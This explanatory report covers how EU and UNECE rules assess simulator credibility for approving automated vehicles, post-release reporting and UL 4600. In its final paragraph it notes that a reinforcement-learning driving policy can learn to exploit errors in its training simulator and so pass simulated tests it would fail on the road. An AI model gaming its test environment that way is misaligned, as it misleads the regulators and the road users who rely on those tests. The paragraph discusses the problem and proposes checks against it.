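Road miles can't cover rare crashes before release, and control variates barely help with rare crashes, so regulators have to decide when to trust a simulator. The European Union has had detailed requirements for this since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles.

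A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to explain the simulation's purpose, assumptions and known limits. It has to compare the simulator's output with real measurements, such as a car's speed over time or when it starts to brake. It also has to find out which inputs affect the result most, calculate how uncertainty in those inputs carries through to the result, and allow a safety margin for that uncertainty. The manufacturer records all of this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority can audit the handbook and run its own physical tests.

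The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulator and road. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for each test. This seems right, because a simulator can be accurate enough for one test and useless for another. But it relies heavily on the authority's judgement, so the authority needs people who can recognise a weak justification.

The EU also requires evidence after release. A manufacturer has to notify the authorities without delay of any crash in which someone needs medical help or an airbag deploys. Every year it has to show that the vehicles perform on the road as predicted in the approval assessment. The EU has so far also limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

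The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, but the main regulation, number 185, is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. Under a parallel text, countries that use a different approval system, such as the United States, can write the rules into their own law.

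These regulations rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The parallel text requires simulation, track tests and real-world driving together. London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers must document numerical errors and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results, but need not meet a set level of realism. He works for a company that sells simulators, so he has an interest in strict requirements, but his account matches the EU's approach. UN experts are still discussing credibility levels and safety margins for virtual testing in other vehicle regulations, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

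UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. To conform, a developer must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe and support each claim with evidence, including evidence that its tools are fit for the job. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of miles or a particular simulator. Its provisions on machine learning would apply to an RL policy as to any other trained network.

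In the EU rules, the sections on simulator credibility and reporting after release do not mention reinforcement learning, and neither do UNECE's published summaries of its new rules. A UN working party is preparing a reference document on AI for June 2027.

A single rule for all training methods may be enough for most purposes, since a crash is just as serious however the policy was trained. But the training method matters in simulator tests, because an RL policy can learn to exploit the errors of the simulator it trained in. The EU asks whether the simulator matches the road, but not whether the manufacturer also trained the policy in it. An authority could require validation runs with the policy it is about to approve, and a test in a second simulator not used for training.
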